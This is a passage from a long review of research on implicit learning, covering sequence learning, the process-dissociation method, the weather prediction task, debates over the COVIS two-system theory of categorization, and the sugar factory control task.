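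The same reluctance makes the test with missing shapes harder to interpret. Someone who knows nothing about the grammar but always picks a shape that isn't on display would score above 20%. With a sequence such as ACFCG, in which each letter stands for a shape, this strategy would succeed 30% of the time on average, and with a sequence of five different shapes it would always succeed. The judgments are better evidence of learning. People who did well on the second round of judgments tended to fill in shapes well, with correlations of .53 in the laboratory and .64 online, but neither score correlated with recall.

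But people may have learned the pattern only after the recall test, since before the judgments the experimenters showed them the legal sequences again and then told them about the pattern. Jenkins and colleagues note that an earlier study with the same kind of exposure found learning immediately, so people may have learned something before the recall test without it affecting their recall. The illegal sequences also consisted mostly of legal pairs, which would have made them nearly as easy to remember as the legal ones.

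The other set of experiments measured reaction times, and most participants showed no learning on any measure. In *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* (Jenkins, Leung and colleagues, 2024), people heard or saw three items in a row and clicked on each one as quickly as possible. One item predicted another, so a sequence that began with "bek", for example, always ended with "jat", whatever the middle item was. People who had learned this pattern should respond faster to "jat" and slow down when a different word replaces it.

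In the first experiment, 28 people worked through more than 400 such sequences without becoming reliably faster at the predictable word. They also performed at chance when completing sequences and when judging whether sequences followed the pattern. The second experiment replaced the nonsense words with familiar things, as in "tree cat bread". Its 38 participants sped up during training but didn't reliably slow down when the pattern was broken. They completed sequences more accurately than chance, but as a group their judgments were no better than chance. The third experiment used abstract shapes and included an easier version in which the predictive shape came immediately before the one it predicted. Its 32 participants showed no learning on any test.

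A few people, three in the first experiment and seven in the second, did very well on the deliberate tests, and their reaction times had also followed the predicted pattern. Across everyone in the second experiment, reaction-time learning correlated .69 with scores on the deliberate tests, but the correlation disappeared without the seven successful learners. Jenkins and colleagues think that people like these most likely learned the pattern explicitly.

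Ten people are too few to support a general conclusion, especially since the researchers selected them by their scores on the deliberate tests. An earlier study by Misyak and colleagues had also found learning in reaction times with a very similar task. Still, the three experiments gave no evidence of a larger group whose reaction times showed they had learned a pattern they couldn't identify when asked.

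People weren't asked to put the pattern into words in either set of experiments, so neither set shows that they can report more than they can use. Reber treated grammaticality judgments as the performance that revealed unconscious knowledge, but in the 2024 experiments they count as one of the more explicit tests, because people have to reflect on what they learned before they answer. The recall experiments still give reason to doubt that indirect measures always detect learning first. A person's judgments can reveal knowledge that her recall doesn't, just as her choice of the next letter can reveal knowledge that she left out of a free report.

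## Do people know the sequence that speeds up their responses?

People usually know at least some of the sequence. Those who cannot describe a sequence they have practiced can often recognize or reproduce pieces of it, especially if a researcher pays them for correct answers. It is harder to show that they also have unconscious knowledge of it. In the best-known attempt, researchers asked people to avoid reproducing the sequence instead of describing it, but others have had trouble repeating the result.

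### How a switch reveals learning

In the serial reaction time task, which Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced in 1987, people press keys to follow a target that moves among a row of positions, usually four. Nobody tells them that the positions form a repeating sequence, and they can do the task without knowing this because the target always shows them which key to press. Mong, McCabe and Clegg (2012) report in *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation* that Nissen and Bullemer found people became faster, apparently without being fully aware of the sequence, and that patients with amnesia learned it too.

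People get faster at almost any task with practice. To find out whether they have learned the sequence itself, researchers replace it with another one late in training and then bring the original back. People who have been using the sequence to prepare for the next target will slow down at the switch and speed up again when the original returns, while those who have only become quicker at pressing keys should be equally fast with both.

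How the two sequences differ also matters. If the target visits the leftmost position unusually often in the original, people could favor that position and slow down at the switch without having learned anything about the order. Jonathan Reed and Peder Johnson avoided this problem in 1994 with sequences such as 342312143241, in which each digit stands for a position and the sequence starts again after the last one. The target visits each position three times, and from each position it goes once to each of the other three. From the current position alone, a person can tell only that the target will move. To predict where, she also needs to know its previous position.

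| Last two positions | Next in 342312143241 | Next in 341243142132 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, then 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, then 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, then 4 | 1 | 3 |

The sequence in the last column is a common replacement. Each position and each pair of positions appears as often as in the original sequence, but a different position follows each pair. People who slow down at the switch must therefore have learned something about stretches of at least three positions.

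But they need not have learned all twelve triplets. Barth (2019), in *Measuring Implicit and Explicit Sequence Learning*, points out that these sequences contain simpler clues. When the target is at position 3 in the original sequence, it is at position 2 two moves later in two cases out of three, which never happens in the replacement sequence. Someone who had learned only this clue would respond faster on some trials and slow down when the sequence changed, but an interviewer who asked her to recite the sequence might conclude that she knew nothing about it.

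### Rules that people did not need to learn

A similar mistake affected one of the most striking early results. In 1988 Pawel Lewicki, Thomas Hill and Maria Bizot used a target that moved among the four quadrants of a screen. The trials came in groups of five, with no visible break between groups. The first two positions in each group were random, and rules determined the other three from the target's previous positions. With practice, people became faster on the last three trials of each group than on the first two, and they slowed down when the rules changed. They could not describe the rules or the groups of five, so Lewicki and his colleagues concluded that they had learned the rules unconsciously.

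Perruchet, Gallego and Savy reanalyzed this task in 1990 and found a simpler explanation. Under the rules, the target never went straight back to the quadrant it had just left, as in top left, top right, top left. Such reversals could happen only on the random trials, so they were rare overall. People who respond more slowly to rare movements would therefore be slower on average on the random trials, even if they knew nothing about the rules or the groups. The detailed pattern of response times fit this explanation.

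So the participants' failure to report the rules was weak evidence that their knowledge was unconscious, just as it was in the grammar experiments. A better question would have been whether they had noticed that the target seldom went straight back to the position it had just left.

### Conflicting tests of awareness

Asking about short pieces of the sequence avoids this problem, but researchers who did so got conflicting results. Perruchet, Bigand and Benoît-Gonin (1997), in *The emergence of explicit knowledge during the early phase of learning*, describe how Reed and Johnson tested people after training. Participants responded to two targets as usual, then indicated where they thought the target had gone next during training. They did no better than a control group that had seen only random positions. Other participants with the same training slowed significantly when the sequence changed,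 which suggests that people had learned something they could not use when asked.

David Shanks and Theresa Johnstone reported the opposite in 1999. They trained people on this kind of sequence, offered payment for correct answers, and found high levels of recognition. The payment may have mattered because people with only a vague memory of a fragment have little reason to search for it unless they are paid for a correct answer. On this view, Reed and Johnson's participants may have had conscious knowledge that the test did not elicit.

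Recognition tests have their own weakness, because people usually respond to a fragment by pressing keys before they judge it, and they could call it familiar because it feels easy to press, without remembering it. But Shanks and Johnstone's participants did not respond faster to old fragments than to new ones during the test, so ease of pressing probably doesn't explain their success. Even when recognition and response speed give different results, Shanks and Perruchet (2002) argue in *Dissociation between priming and recognition in the expression of sequential knowledge* that a model with a single underlying variable can produce the difference.

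### Asking people to avoid the sequence

In 2001, the psychologists Arnaud Destrebecqz and Axel Cleeremans tried to bypass the dispute with a method from memory research. They assumed that people can control how they use conscious knowledge but not how they use unconscious knowledge. If so, asking people to act against what they have learned should separate the two.

*Implicit learning revealed by the method of opposition* (Curran, 2001) explains the method with an experiment by Larry Jacoby, who developed it. People read a list of names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and learned that none of them was famous. Later they judged whether these and other names were famous. Anyone who remembered reading "Sebastian Weisdorf" on the list would know to answer no. But people who had been distracted while reading were more likely to call a name famous if it had been on the list. The name seemed familiar,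 and they had no reason to discount this if they didn't remember reading it on the list.

Destrebecqz and Cleeremans trained 24 students on one of the two sequences in the table above. Half of them saw the next target as soon as they pressed a key. The other half had a 250-millisecond pause, meant to give them time to prepare consciously for the next position. Everyone completed 15 blocks of 96 trials. In block 13, the other sequence replaced the trained one.

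The researchers then told the students that the targets had followed a repeating pattern and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible in 96 key presses, relying on intuition if they could not remember it. Next, the students had to press keys another 96 times while avoiding the pattern. They were not allowed to press the same key twice in a row. Finally, they rated 24 three-position fragments as old or new, and the best score earned $10.

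| | No pause (12 people) | 250 ms pause (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing when the sequence changed | 68 ms | 100 ms |
| Reproducing the trained sequence | Above chance | Above chance |
| When avoiding it: triplets from the trained sequence | 37.7 | 30.4 |
| When avoiding it: triplets from the other sequence | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Telling old fragments from new | No | Yes |

Both groups had learned, and the difference between 68 and 100 milliseconds was not statistically significant. Both could also reproduce some of the sequence, which many researchers would have taken as a sign of conscious knowledge. But the students who trained without a pause kept producing pieces of the sequence even when trying not to. Destrebecqz and Cleeremans concluded that these students' knowledge was at least partly unconscious.

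The comparison with the other sequence matters because simple chance is a poor baseline here. Three keys are allowed after any two presses, so random pressing would complete a trained triplet a third of the time. But people who make up sequences tend to avoid reversals such as 1-2-1, and each of these sequences contains only one reversal. By Barth's calculation, someone who knew nothing but never reversed would score about 46%. Avoiding reversals raises the score for the untrained sequence just as much, so comparing 37.7 with 31.6 is fairer.

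That difference came from only 12 people and was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. The pause differed during the tests as well as during training, so it may have affected how well people could use their knowledge. A later experiment varied the pause separately in training and in the recognition test, and neither change affected recognition among people who had learned the sequence incidentally.

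### Putting numbers on control

Destrebecqz and Cleeremans compared people's scores on inclusion, the task of reproducing the sequence, with their scores on exclusion, the task of avoiding it. Jacoby's full method, the process-dissociation procedure, uses these two scores to estimate how much of each kind of knowledge people have, but Destrebecqz and Cleeremans did not make those estimates.

Let C be the probability that controlled knowledge decides a response. Let A be the probability that, without such control, a person presses the key that continues the trained sequence. In the inclusion task, she can continue the sequence in two ways. She may know the next position and press it deliberately, which happens with probability C. If not, with probability 1 − C, she may still press it automatically:

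Inclusion = C + (1 − C)A

In the exclusion task, controlled knowledge makes her press a different key. She therefore continues the sequence only when control fails and the automatic response happens to be the trained one:

Exclusion = (1 − C)A

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves C = Inclusion − Exclusion. Dividing the exclusion score by 1 − C then gives A.

Suppose someone continues the trained sequence on 60% of her presses when she tries to reproduce it and on 30% when she tries to avoid it. C is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and A is 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Her exclusion score is below the 33% expected from random pressing, but under these equations it still implies some automatic knowledge, because guessing whenever control failed would have given her a score of only 0.70 × 0.33, or about 23%.

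If she instead scored 40% on both tasks, C would be zero and A would be 0.40. Destrebecqz and Cleeremans found roughly this pattern in the condition without a pause. But A covers everything that happens without control, including guesses and habits such as avoiding reversals, so only the part of A above a suitable baseline measures unconscious knowledge.

Mong and colleagues used these equations with a recognition test. They trained 46 students on two sequences, one after the other. In the inclusion task, students had to say "old" to a sequence from either half of training, and in the exclusion task they had to say it only to a sequence from a particular half. The estimates suggested that controlled and automatic processes both contributed to their answers. However, if a student clearly remembered a sequence but forgot when she had practiced it, the equations would count a conscious memory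 as an automatic influence. Mong and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such cases are uncommon.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Leonora Wilkinson and David Shanks tried to replicate the 2001 finding in 2004 and failed. According to Fu, Fu and Dienes (2007), in *Implicit sequence learning and conscious awareness*, people trained without a pause produced more of the sequence when trying to reproduce it than when trying to avoid it, so they had some control over their knowledge. When trying to avoid it, they produced no more of the trained sequence than of the untrained one. Wilkinson and Shanks also tried a version they expected to be more sensitive, in which people generated one position at a time, and again failed to find the effect. Norman, Price and Duff reported the same pattern in 2006.

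These failures don't rule out a real effect. Fu and colleagues note that the two teams had about an 80% and a 75% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so either could have missed it by chance. Destrebecqz and Cleeremans had also replicated their own result in 2003. But in Destrebecqz's 2004 study, *The effect of explicit knowledge on sequence learning*, people avoided the sequence well enough that their scores did not exceed the baseline.

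Fu and colleagues noticed that Wilkinson and Shanks had rewarded good performance on the generation tests, while Destrebecqz and Cleeremans had not. They trained 56 students without a pause and then offered half of them an extra 50 yuan for doing well. When trying to avoid the trained sequence, students without the offer still produced more of it than of the other sequence, but students with the offer did not. Since the offer came after training, and both groups had slowed down equally when the sequence changed, the reward must have affected how students used their knowledge.

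Fu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of motivation on the expression of unconscious knowledge. The result also fits another explanation, that some of the knowledge that looked uncontrollable may have been conscious, but students didn't make the effort to use it until they had a reason to. Even the unrewarded students produced more of the sequence in the inclusion task than in the exclusion task, so they had at least some control.

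A reward did not always remove the effect. In two further experiments, Fu and colleagues made the sequence less reliable or shortened the training, and people still produced too much of it when trying to avoid it. This fits the idea that weak knowledge is harder to control, but such knowledge may also be conscious and too vague for people to recognize what to avoid.

### When conscious knowledge isn't used

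The equations assume that C is the same in both tasks, meaning that people use conscious knowledge as effectively to avoid a sequence as to reproduce it. Wilkinson and Shanks suspected this was wrong. Someone told to avoid the sequence might press 1-2-3-4 over and over, without checking whether this included any part of the sequence she remembered.

Barth, Christoph Stahl and Hilde Haider tested the assumption by giving people knowledge that was certainly conscious. In one experiment, 147 people practiced a six-position sequence that the target followed only some of the time. Afterward, the researchers told most of them where the target usually went from one or two of the positions. This information helped people reproduce the sequence, but when they tried to avoid the sequence, they produced just as much of it overall. Practice at avoiding a specific transition helped some people avoid the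 transitions they had been told about, though not completely.

In two more experiments, with 121 and 179 people, the researchers estimated C separately for each task. C was clearly higher for inclusion in both experiments. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.08 to 0.54 in one experiment and 0.27 to 0.63 in the other. A version of the model that forced C to be equal across tasks fit the data poorly.

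An example from Barth shows how much this can distort the results. Suppose C is really 0.8 for inclusion but only 0.4 for exclusion, and A is 0.25, which in this example is the level expected from guessing. The scores will be:

Inclusion = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85

Exclusion = 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15

A researcher who assumes a single C will calculate it as 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 and A as 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50. She will conclude that people have a good deal of unconscious knowledge when they have none.

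People in these experiments were told the transitions, and they might have better control over knowledge they had worked out for themselves. Barth doubts this would save the method, partly because the knowledge would have the same content either way.

The distortion weakens the original 2001 argument less, because that argument relied on exclusion scores above baseline. In the equations, someone who fails to use her conscious knowledge and guesses instead will score at the guessing level, not above it. She could score higher by reproducing familiar runs out of laziness, but the equations would count this as automatic. Barth suggests a different weakness, which is that Destrebecqz and Cleeremans had only 12 people per group and could easily have missed some conscious knowledge in the group without a pause.

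The method can also indicate knowledge when there was nothing to learn. In another experiment by Stahl, Barth and Haider, 190 people practiced irregular sequences or only familiarized themselves with the task. They still seemed to have some controllable knowledge, because they avoided reversals more when asked to reproduce a sequence than when asked to avoid one. When the researchers left reversals out of the analysis, the difference between the two tasks disappeared.

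### What does each kind of knowledge speed up?

Researchers can also compare conscious and unconscious knowledge by looking at how each makes people faster. Barth, Stahl and Haider (2025), in *How Implicit Sequence Learning and Explicit Sequence Knowledge Are Expressed*, gave 123 people a task with six positions and a limit of half a second per response. For some people, the target followed the sequence about 60% of the time throughout. For the others, blocks in which it always followed the sequence alternated with random blocks. The researchers told about half of the people in each condition the full sequence before they began.

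They analyzed the responses of 106 participants with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a response as a decision made once enough evidence has built up. Learning could speed up responses by making a person lean toward a key before the target appears, gather evidence for it more quickly afterward, or spend less time seeing the target and moving a finger.

With the unreliable sequence, people increasingly favored the expected key, and evidence for it built up faster. They were also quicker to carry out the expected movement, but not to detect the target. The pattern was the same among people who thought the positions were random and could report almost none of the sequence. People who knew the sequence in advance were not significantly faster and made more errors when the target appeared in an unexpected position.

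In the fully predictable blocks, people used the 250-millisecond pause before each target to prepare the next key press. They were strongly biased toward the expected key and pressed it almost as soon as anything appeared, so the time for seeing and moving fell sharply. They did not accumulate evidence faster, probably because they hardly needed any. People who had not been told the sequence showed much the same pattern, and many could report much of the sequence afterward.

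These differences are not a test of awareness, because people who knew the unreliable sequence responded much like those who didn't. Conscious knowledge changed how people did the task mainly when the sequence was reliable enough to plan around.

The interviews also give a reason to be careful with reports collected at the end of an experiment. Of the 26 people who had been told the unreliable sequence in advance, only 12 said afterward that they had worked with a sequence at all, compared with 14 of the 27 who had been told nothing. Barth and colleagues think most of the informed participants had forgotten the sequence, perhaps because they could make so little use of it.

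## Can people say how they sort things into categories?

People can often describe how they sort things, though not always accurately. Researchers introduced the weather prediction task as a case of learning without awareness, but healthy adults know a good deal about how they do the task. The evidence is more mixed for categories whose boundaries are hard to put into words. Much of the research on these categories is about whether people learn them with a separate system, which is a different question from whether their knowledge is conscious.

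### Predicting the weather from cards

In the weather prediction task, people see one, two or three cards from a set of four, predict rain or sunshine, and find out whether they were right. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* (Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex, 2022) describes the original version, in which one card went with rain 75% of the time and the others 57%, 43% and 25% of the time. No card is fully reliable, so even the best prediction is sometimes wrong.

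Barbara Knowlton, Larry Squire and Mark Gluck, who introduced the task in 1994, reasoned that this would stop people from memorizing what the cards meant. They expected people to learn the probabilities gradually and without awareness instead, and to combine the evidence from all the cards they saw. Early results from patients with amnesia seemed to support this.

In 2002 Gluck, Daphna Shohamy and Catherine Myers took four strategies that participants had described, worked out which predictions each would produce, and compared these with each person's actual predictions. The table shows how often each strategy would succeed in the version that Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues used, which had cartoon sea animals instead of cards and probabilities of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. A prediction counts as correct if it is the more likely outcome for that combination of cues, and the scores leave out seven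 trials on which the cues cancel out.

| Strategy | Correct |
|---|---|
| Combine all the cues | 100% |
| Go by one strong cue and ignore the rest | 89% |
| Go by one weak cue and ignore the rest | 67% |
| Learn what each cue means alone, and guess when there are several | 65% |

Someone who says "snow" whenever a particular fish appears and "sun" whenever it doesn't will be right 89% of the time. She can state everything she knows in one sentence. A good score is therefore no evidence that a person has unconsciously combined four probabilities.

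Gluck and his colleagues found that most people started with the last strategy in the table. *Generalized lessons about sequence learning from the study of the serial reaction time task* puts the share at about 80–90% early in training. Some people later switched to using a single card or combining cards. But people did not always report using the strategy that best fit their predictions, which looks like a lack of insight.

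The mismatch may also come from the way strategies were fitted to people's answers. On the animal version, 66 of the 93 scored trials show more than one cue, so the last strategy amounts to guessing on most trials. A person with no strategy would give much the same answers. A later team that included Gluck and his colleagues argued that the 2002 analysis had misclassified such people. People also switch strategies partway through, so a description given at the end may cover only the latest one.

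### Asking about the cards more closely

Lagnado, Newell and colleagues (2006), in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, replaced the general question about strategy with more specific measures, including trial-by-trial ratings. They asked people separately what the cards predicted and how much they relied on each card in their own judgments. The two can differ, since a person might know that a card is a good sign of rain but give it little weight. In three experiments, people learned the task and showed accurate knowledge of both.

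Lagnado and colleagues also estimated how strongly each card influenced a person's predictions over a moving window of trials. The estimates suggested that people gradually learned how often each card went with each outcome. Someone who is still learning knows little about the cards that predict the outcome only weakly, so her predictions can resemble a simple strategy that she never adopted. That would explain why her description of what she did doesn't match that strategy.

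Asking for ratings on every trial could also have made people think harder about the cards. But other studies suggest the same thing. Price (2005), in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that people who were more aware of the structure of the weather task, and better at testing hypotheses, predicted more accurately. Kemény (2014), in *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization*, tested whether primary school children, at least, learn the task implicitly, and concluded that they don't.

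Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues tested 22 adults, who mostly relied on the two strong cues and used the weak ones secondarily, a strategy that is easy to describe. When both strong cues appeared and pointed to opposite outcomes, the weak ones didn't affect their choices, although someone combining all the cues would have used them to break the tie.

One result fits the original claim better. *Asking the right questions* (Kalra, 2025), a review of research on how memory systems interact, describes a study by Foerde and colleagues in which people did a second task while they learned. The second task reduced what people knew about the cards when asked, but not the accuracy of their predictions. So people may not need all their reportable knowledge to do well. But this doesn't show that the knowledge they used was unconscious, because a person can lose track of the weak cards and still predict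 well from a strong one.

### A boundary that is hard to describe

Rule-based and information-integration categories offer a cleaner comparison, because researchers can use the same items for both and change only the boundary. Ashby and Crossley (2010), in *Interactions between Declarative and Procedural-Learning Categorization Systems*, used striped disks. For each disk, a computer drew two numbers, x and y, between 0 and 100. The first set how closely packed the stripes were, and the second set their angle:

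Stripe frequency = x/30 + 0.25 cycles per degree of visual angle

Angle = 0.9y degrees

In their information-integration task, a disk belonged to category A if x was less than y, and otherwise to category B. The boundary is the diagonal line y = x. In terms of what people see, a disk belongs to A if

Angle > 27 × (stripe frequency − 0.25)

The table compares this with a rule-based task in which a disk belongs to A if x is less than 50 or, in words, "if the stripes are wide".

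| x | y | Stripe frequency | Angle | Rule-based category | Information-integration category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0.92 | 36° | A | A |
| 20 | 10 | 0.92 | 9° | A | B |
| 60 | 40 | 2.25 | 36° | B | B |
| 60 | 80 | 2.25 | 72° | B | A |

With the diagonal boundary, neither stripe width nor angle alone determines a disk's category. "A if x is less than y" is a short rule, but people never see x and y, and everyday language has no common unit for comparing stripe width with angle. If the disks are spread evenly over the whole range, the best rule about a single feature, such as "A if the angle is above 45°", classifies only 75% of them correctly.

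Ashby and Crossley gave 22 students 1,200 trials on this task over two days. They then tested which kind of boundary best described each student's last 100 answers. A diagonal boundary fit best for 16 students and a simple verbal rule for the other six.

### A theory with two competing systems

In 1998, F. Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), a theory that people learn the two kinds of category with different systems. In this theory, people use the verbal system to make up simple rules and test them, holding the current rule in working memory. They use the implicit, or procedural, system to learn which response to give to items in each part of the possible range, as rewards strengthen the responses that led to them.

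Both systems produce an answer on each trial, and which answer the person gives depends partly on how well each system has done so far. The verbal system has an advantage at first, but the procedural system eventually takes over if no simple rule works well. On this account, someone who has mastered the diagonal boundary cannot state it because the system that learned it doesn't use verbal rules.

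The theory predicts that some changes to a task should harm one kind of learning much more than the other.

| Change to the task | Learning it should harm | Reason according to COVIS |
|---|---|---|
| Delay feedback by several seconds | Information-integration | The procedural system needs a reward signal while the brain activity behind the response persists |
| Show the category name before the item | Information-integration | The procedural system learns from reward that follows a response |
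| Swap the response keys after training | Information-integration | The procedural system has learned particular responses |
| Add a memory task or cut the time for thinking about feedback | Rule-based | The verbal system needs working memory |

Ashby and his colleagues reported results that matched all of these predictions. For example, in a 2003 study by Maddox, Ashby and Bohil, people learned almost nothing about information-integration categories when feedback came at least 2.5 seconds after they answered.

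### Are the tasks different in other ways?

The usual rule-based task involves one feature and the usual information-integration task involves two. A change that harms performance only on the information-integration task may therefore affect any task with two relevant features, or any harder task, whether or not people can state the rule.

Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2015), in *Feedback can be superior to observational training*, tested this for the second prediction in the table. They gave 80 people either an information-integration task or a rule-based task in which both features mattered, as in "large, horizontal lines belong to category A, and all others to B". An earlier study had found that people make similar numbers of errors on the two tasks. Half the people in each task saw the category name before each line, and the other half answered and then got feedback.

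Feedback led to better learning on both tasks. Edmunds and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 0.18, so the data were five to six times more likely if the two tasks benefited equally than if the benefit differed by about 15 percentage points, as the original results had suggested. In a second experiment, they used a two-feature rule that matched the original one-feature tasks in category overlap and overall performance, and feedback again led to better learning. They concluded that the number of relevant features explains the original result better than two learning systems do. The original researchers had tried making their one-feature task harder and still found no significant advantage for feedback, but they tested only five people per condition.

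The effect of delayed feedback depended on what people saw during the delay. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, had 130 students sort striped patches into four categories and gave feedback after half a second or five seconds. During the wait, they saw another striped patch, which varied from trial to trial. The longer delay impaired information-integration learning but had little effect on rule-based learning, as COVIS predicts.

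Dunn and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 80 students and a fixed cross-hatched pattern during the wait. The delay no longer harmed information-integration learning more than rule-based learning. If learning failed because the reward signal came too late, the picture shown during the wait should not have mattered. More likely, the varying patches interfered with students' memory of the patch they had just sorted. This would matter more for a diagonal boundary, because students needed to remember both features accurately. Two further experiments, in which students learned the right answer after each mistake, also showed an effect of delay with the varying patches, though a smaller one, and none with the fixed pattern.

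In their commentary *Deferred Feedback Does not Dissociate Implicit and Explicit Category-Learning Systems*, Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky (2019) also challenged related evidence about feedback that comes only after a block of trials.

### Counting the causes behind two scores

Even a real difference between the tasks may not mean that there are two systems. Suppose both scores depend on a single quantity, such as how much a person has learned, but rule-based scores level off sooner. A distraction that reduces learning will then barely lower the rule-based score while clearly lowering the other. An ordinary analysis of variance would show that the distraction affected the two tasks differently.

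State-trace analysis makes a weaker assumption. A single underlying quantity L can affect the two scores in different ways, as long as more of L never lowers either of them:

Rule-based score = f(L)

Information-integration score = g(L)

If this is right, the experimental conditions must rank in the same order on both tasks, apart from ties. Plotting one score against the other will give points on a single rising curve. The made-up scores below show the difference.

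| Condition | Rule-based | Information-integration |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 80% | 60% |
| Late in training | 95% | 80% |
| Late, with distraction X | 93% | 70% |
| Late, with distraction Y | 93% | 55% |

Distraction X lowers scores by two points on one task and ten on the other, but a single quantity can explain this because the first three conditions come in the same order on both tasks. With distraction Y, people do better on the rule-based task than early in training but worse on the other, so no value of L can produce both scores, and at least two things must have changed.

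Dunn and colleagues applied this test to an experiment in which swapping the response keys had mainly harmed information-integration performance. They could not rule out that a single underlying quantity explained the results. Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2010), in *The dimensionality of perceptual category learning*, examined a study in which a memory task had mainly harmed rule-based learning. The original data appeared to require two quantities, but three modified repetitions pointed to one.

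Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, carried out a much larger check, using a list of supporting evidence that Ashby and a colleague had published in 2017. They found usable data in 28 of the list's 38 papers. Only 10 of the 63 sets of results significantly violated the single-quantity account, including one of the five on delayed feedback. They left out Dunn and colleagues' study, which had already used the method. However, they reported that a later analysis had traced that study's one apparent violation, in the first delay experiment, to averaging over different groups of learners.

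These numbers don't show that the other 53 results came from a single quantity. Many of the experiments had few conditions or participants, and Stephens and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been too weak to detect a violation. Ten violations is also more than the roughly three expected by chance from 63 independent tests, although some tests reused the same data. In one of the studies with a violation, pressure to perform well improved information-integration learning but impaired rule-based learning, a reversal that is hard to explain with a single quantity.

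### Replies from supporters of two systems

Ashby objected in 2014 that the number of underlying quantities need not equal the number of systems. As Edmunds and colleagues explain, a single-system model can produce two separate curves if one of its settings changes, such as how much attention it gives each feature. Two curves therefore don't prove that there are two systems. A single curve is also compatible with two systems, because a change to the task might affect both in the same way.

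Supporters have also long argued that no single experiment can settle the question. In *Single Versus Multiple Systems of Learning and Memory*, Ashby and Ell expected that a clever researcher could build a single-system model for almost any one set of results, and they wanted evidence from the brain as well as behavior. They agreed with critics that a change that merely harms one task more than the other is weak evidence. Combining many kinds of evidence is reasonable, but a long list of behavioral results adds less if most share the same weakness.

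Ashby and Crossley's experiments raise a problem for both sides. Besides the diagonal task, they used categories that required the diagonal boundary for some disks and a simple rule for the others. Only 2 of 53 people appeared to use the right kind of strategy, even though most people could learn the diagonal boundary by itself. If people had two systems that worked independently, they should have been able to learn the mixed categories, and Ashby and Crossley argue that the leading single-system theories also predict this. They conclude that the systems inhibit each other.

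Sudden learning also suggests that finding a rule is a distinct process. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, found that people learning rule-based categories made abrupt jumps, as if they had just discovered the rule. The leading single-system models failed to reproduce these jumps, but so did COVIS, because they all learn by small adjustments.

More recent work has moved away from assigning each task to one system. Kalra and colleagues had people learn a rule about the shapes of items before training. During training, one category also tended to have warm colors and the other cool colors. People later answered more slowly when color and shape pointed to different categories, so the colors had influenced them even though the shape rule was enough to sort the items. Kalra interprets this as both systems contributing to one decision. The slowing doesn't show whether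 people had noticed the colors.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* offers a compromise. In its simulations, a single neural network learned both by using examples in its current input and by gradually changing its connections. These two ways of learning had different properties and competed with each other, producing the kind of double dissociation that researchers had taken as evidence for separate systems.

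### What people say about the categories

In *Dissociable learning processes, associative theory, and testimonial reviews*, Wills, Edmunds and colleagues (2019) criticized a review that had classified information-integration learning as implicit. They pointed out that people readily report explicit strategies in this task.

These reports can be consistent with the finding that a diagonal boundary fit most of Ashby and Crossley's students best. That analysis compared only the strategies on its list, and a person can approximate a diagonal with a rule that wasn't on it. Suppose she calls a disk A if its angle is above 60° and B if it is below 30°, and otherwise decides by whether the stripes are wide. If the disks are spread evenly over the range, she will be right 86% of the time.

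A sloping line can match about 93% of her answers, while no rule about one feature, and no single "this and that" rule, would match more than 83%. A researcher comparing only those options would probably conclude that she was integrating the two features in a way she couldn't put into words, even though she could recite her rule. This example shows how a researcher could misclassify a student, but not how many of the 16 students used such a rule.

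Reporting an explicit strategy also doesn't prove that a person uses it. Someone who has learned the diagonal by practice might offer a simple rule because the experimenter asked for an explanation. Researchers can check this much as Dulany and colleagues checked the rules people reported for letter strings. If the rule she describes would get 86% right but she scores 95%, she has left something out. If the rule predicts her answers, including her mistakes, there is less reason to think she knows anything more.

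A learner may still be conscious of what she leaves out of her description, because the boundary may be hard to describe with the words available. She might know that narrower stripes need a steeper angle to belong to A, and be able to sketch the diagonal, without being able to say exactly how much steeper. Edmunds and colleagues allowed for this by letting people explain their strategies in words or pictures. People could also learn an easily stated rule without noticing it, so a category that is easy to describe isn't necessarily learned consciously.

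Price found that awareness of the structure was related to accuracy on the weather task but not on an information-integration task. This is some evidence that people can do the second task well without understanding it. But a person who sorts the disks by the three-part rule would fail a question about the diagonal, even though she knows exactly how she is sorting them.

Kalra also describes a study by Rosedahl and colleagues in which telling people the best strategy improved rule-based learning but not information-integration learning. People told about a diagonal boundary know it consciously but still need practice to judge whether a given disk falls above or below it. Their remaining mistakes show how hard the rule is to apply, and are weak evidence about whether people who learned the boundary by practice were aware of it.

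## When does learned knowledge become reportable?

No fixed amount of practice makes knowledge reportable. Some people can describe a hidden sequence after a few minutes, while others practice much longer and never notice it. Simple patterns are easier to report, and people seem more likely to find a pattern when something prompts them to look for one. It is less clear whether knowledge becomes reportable just by getting stronger.

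### Practice and instruction in the sugar factory

Some of the best-known evidence comes from the simulated sugar factory, where people control output through the number of workers. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation behind it:

New output = 2 × workers − previous output

Workers are counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, and both range from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of trials, the program also randomly moves the result up or down by one unit.

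Suppose there are no random changes, output is 5,000 tons, and the manager hires 800 workers. The next output is 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. If she keeps 800 workers, output falls back to 5,000 tons, then rises to 11,000 again. To reach a target of 9,000 tons from 5,000, she should hire 700 workers, because 7 is halfway between 5 and 9. This halfway rule works from any output, so a person who has worked it out can state it in one sentence.

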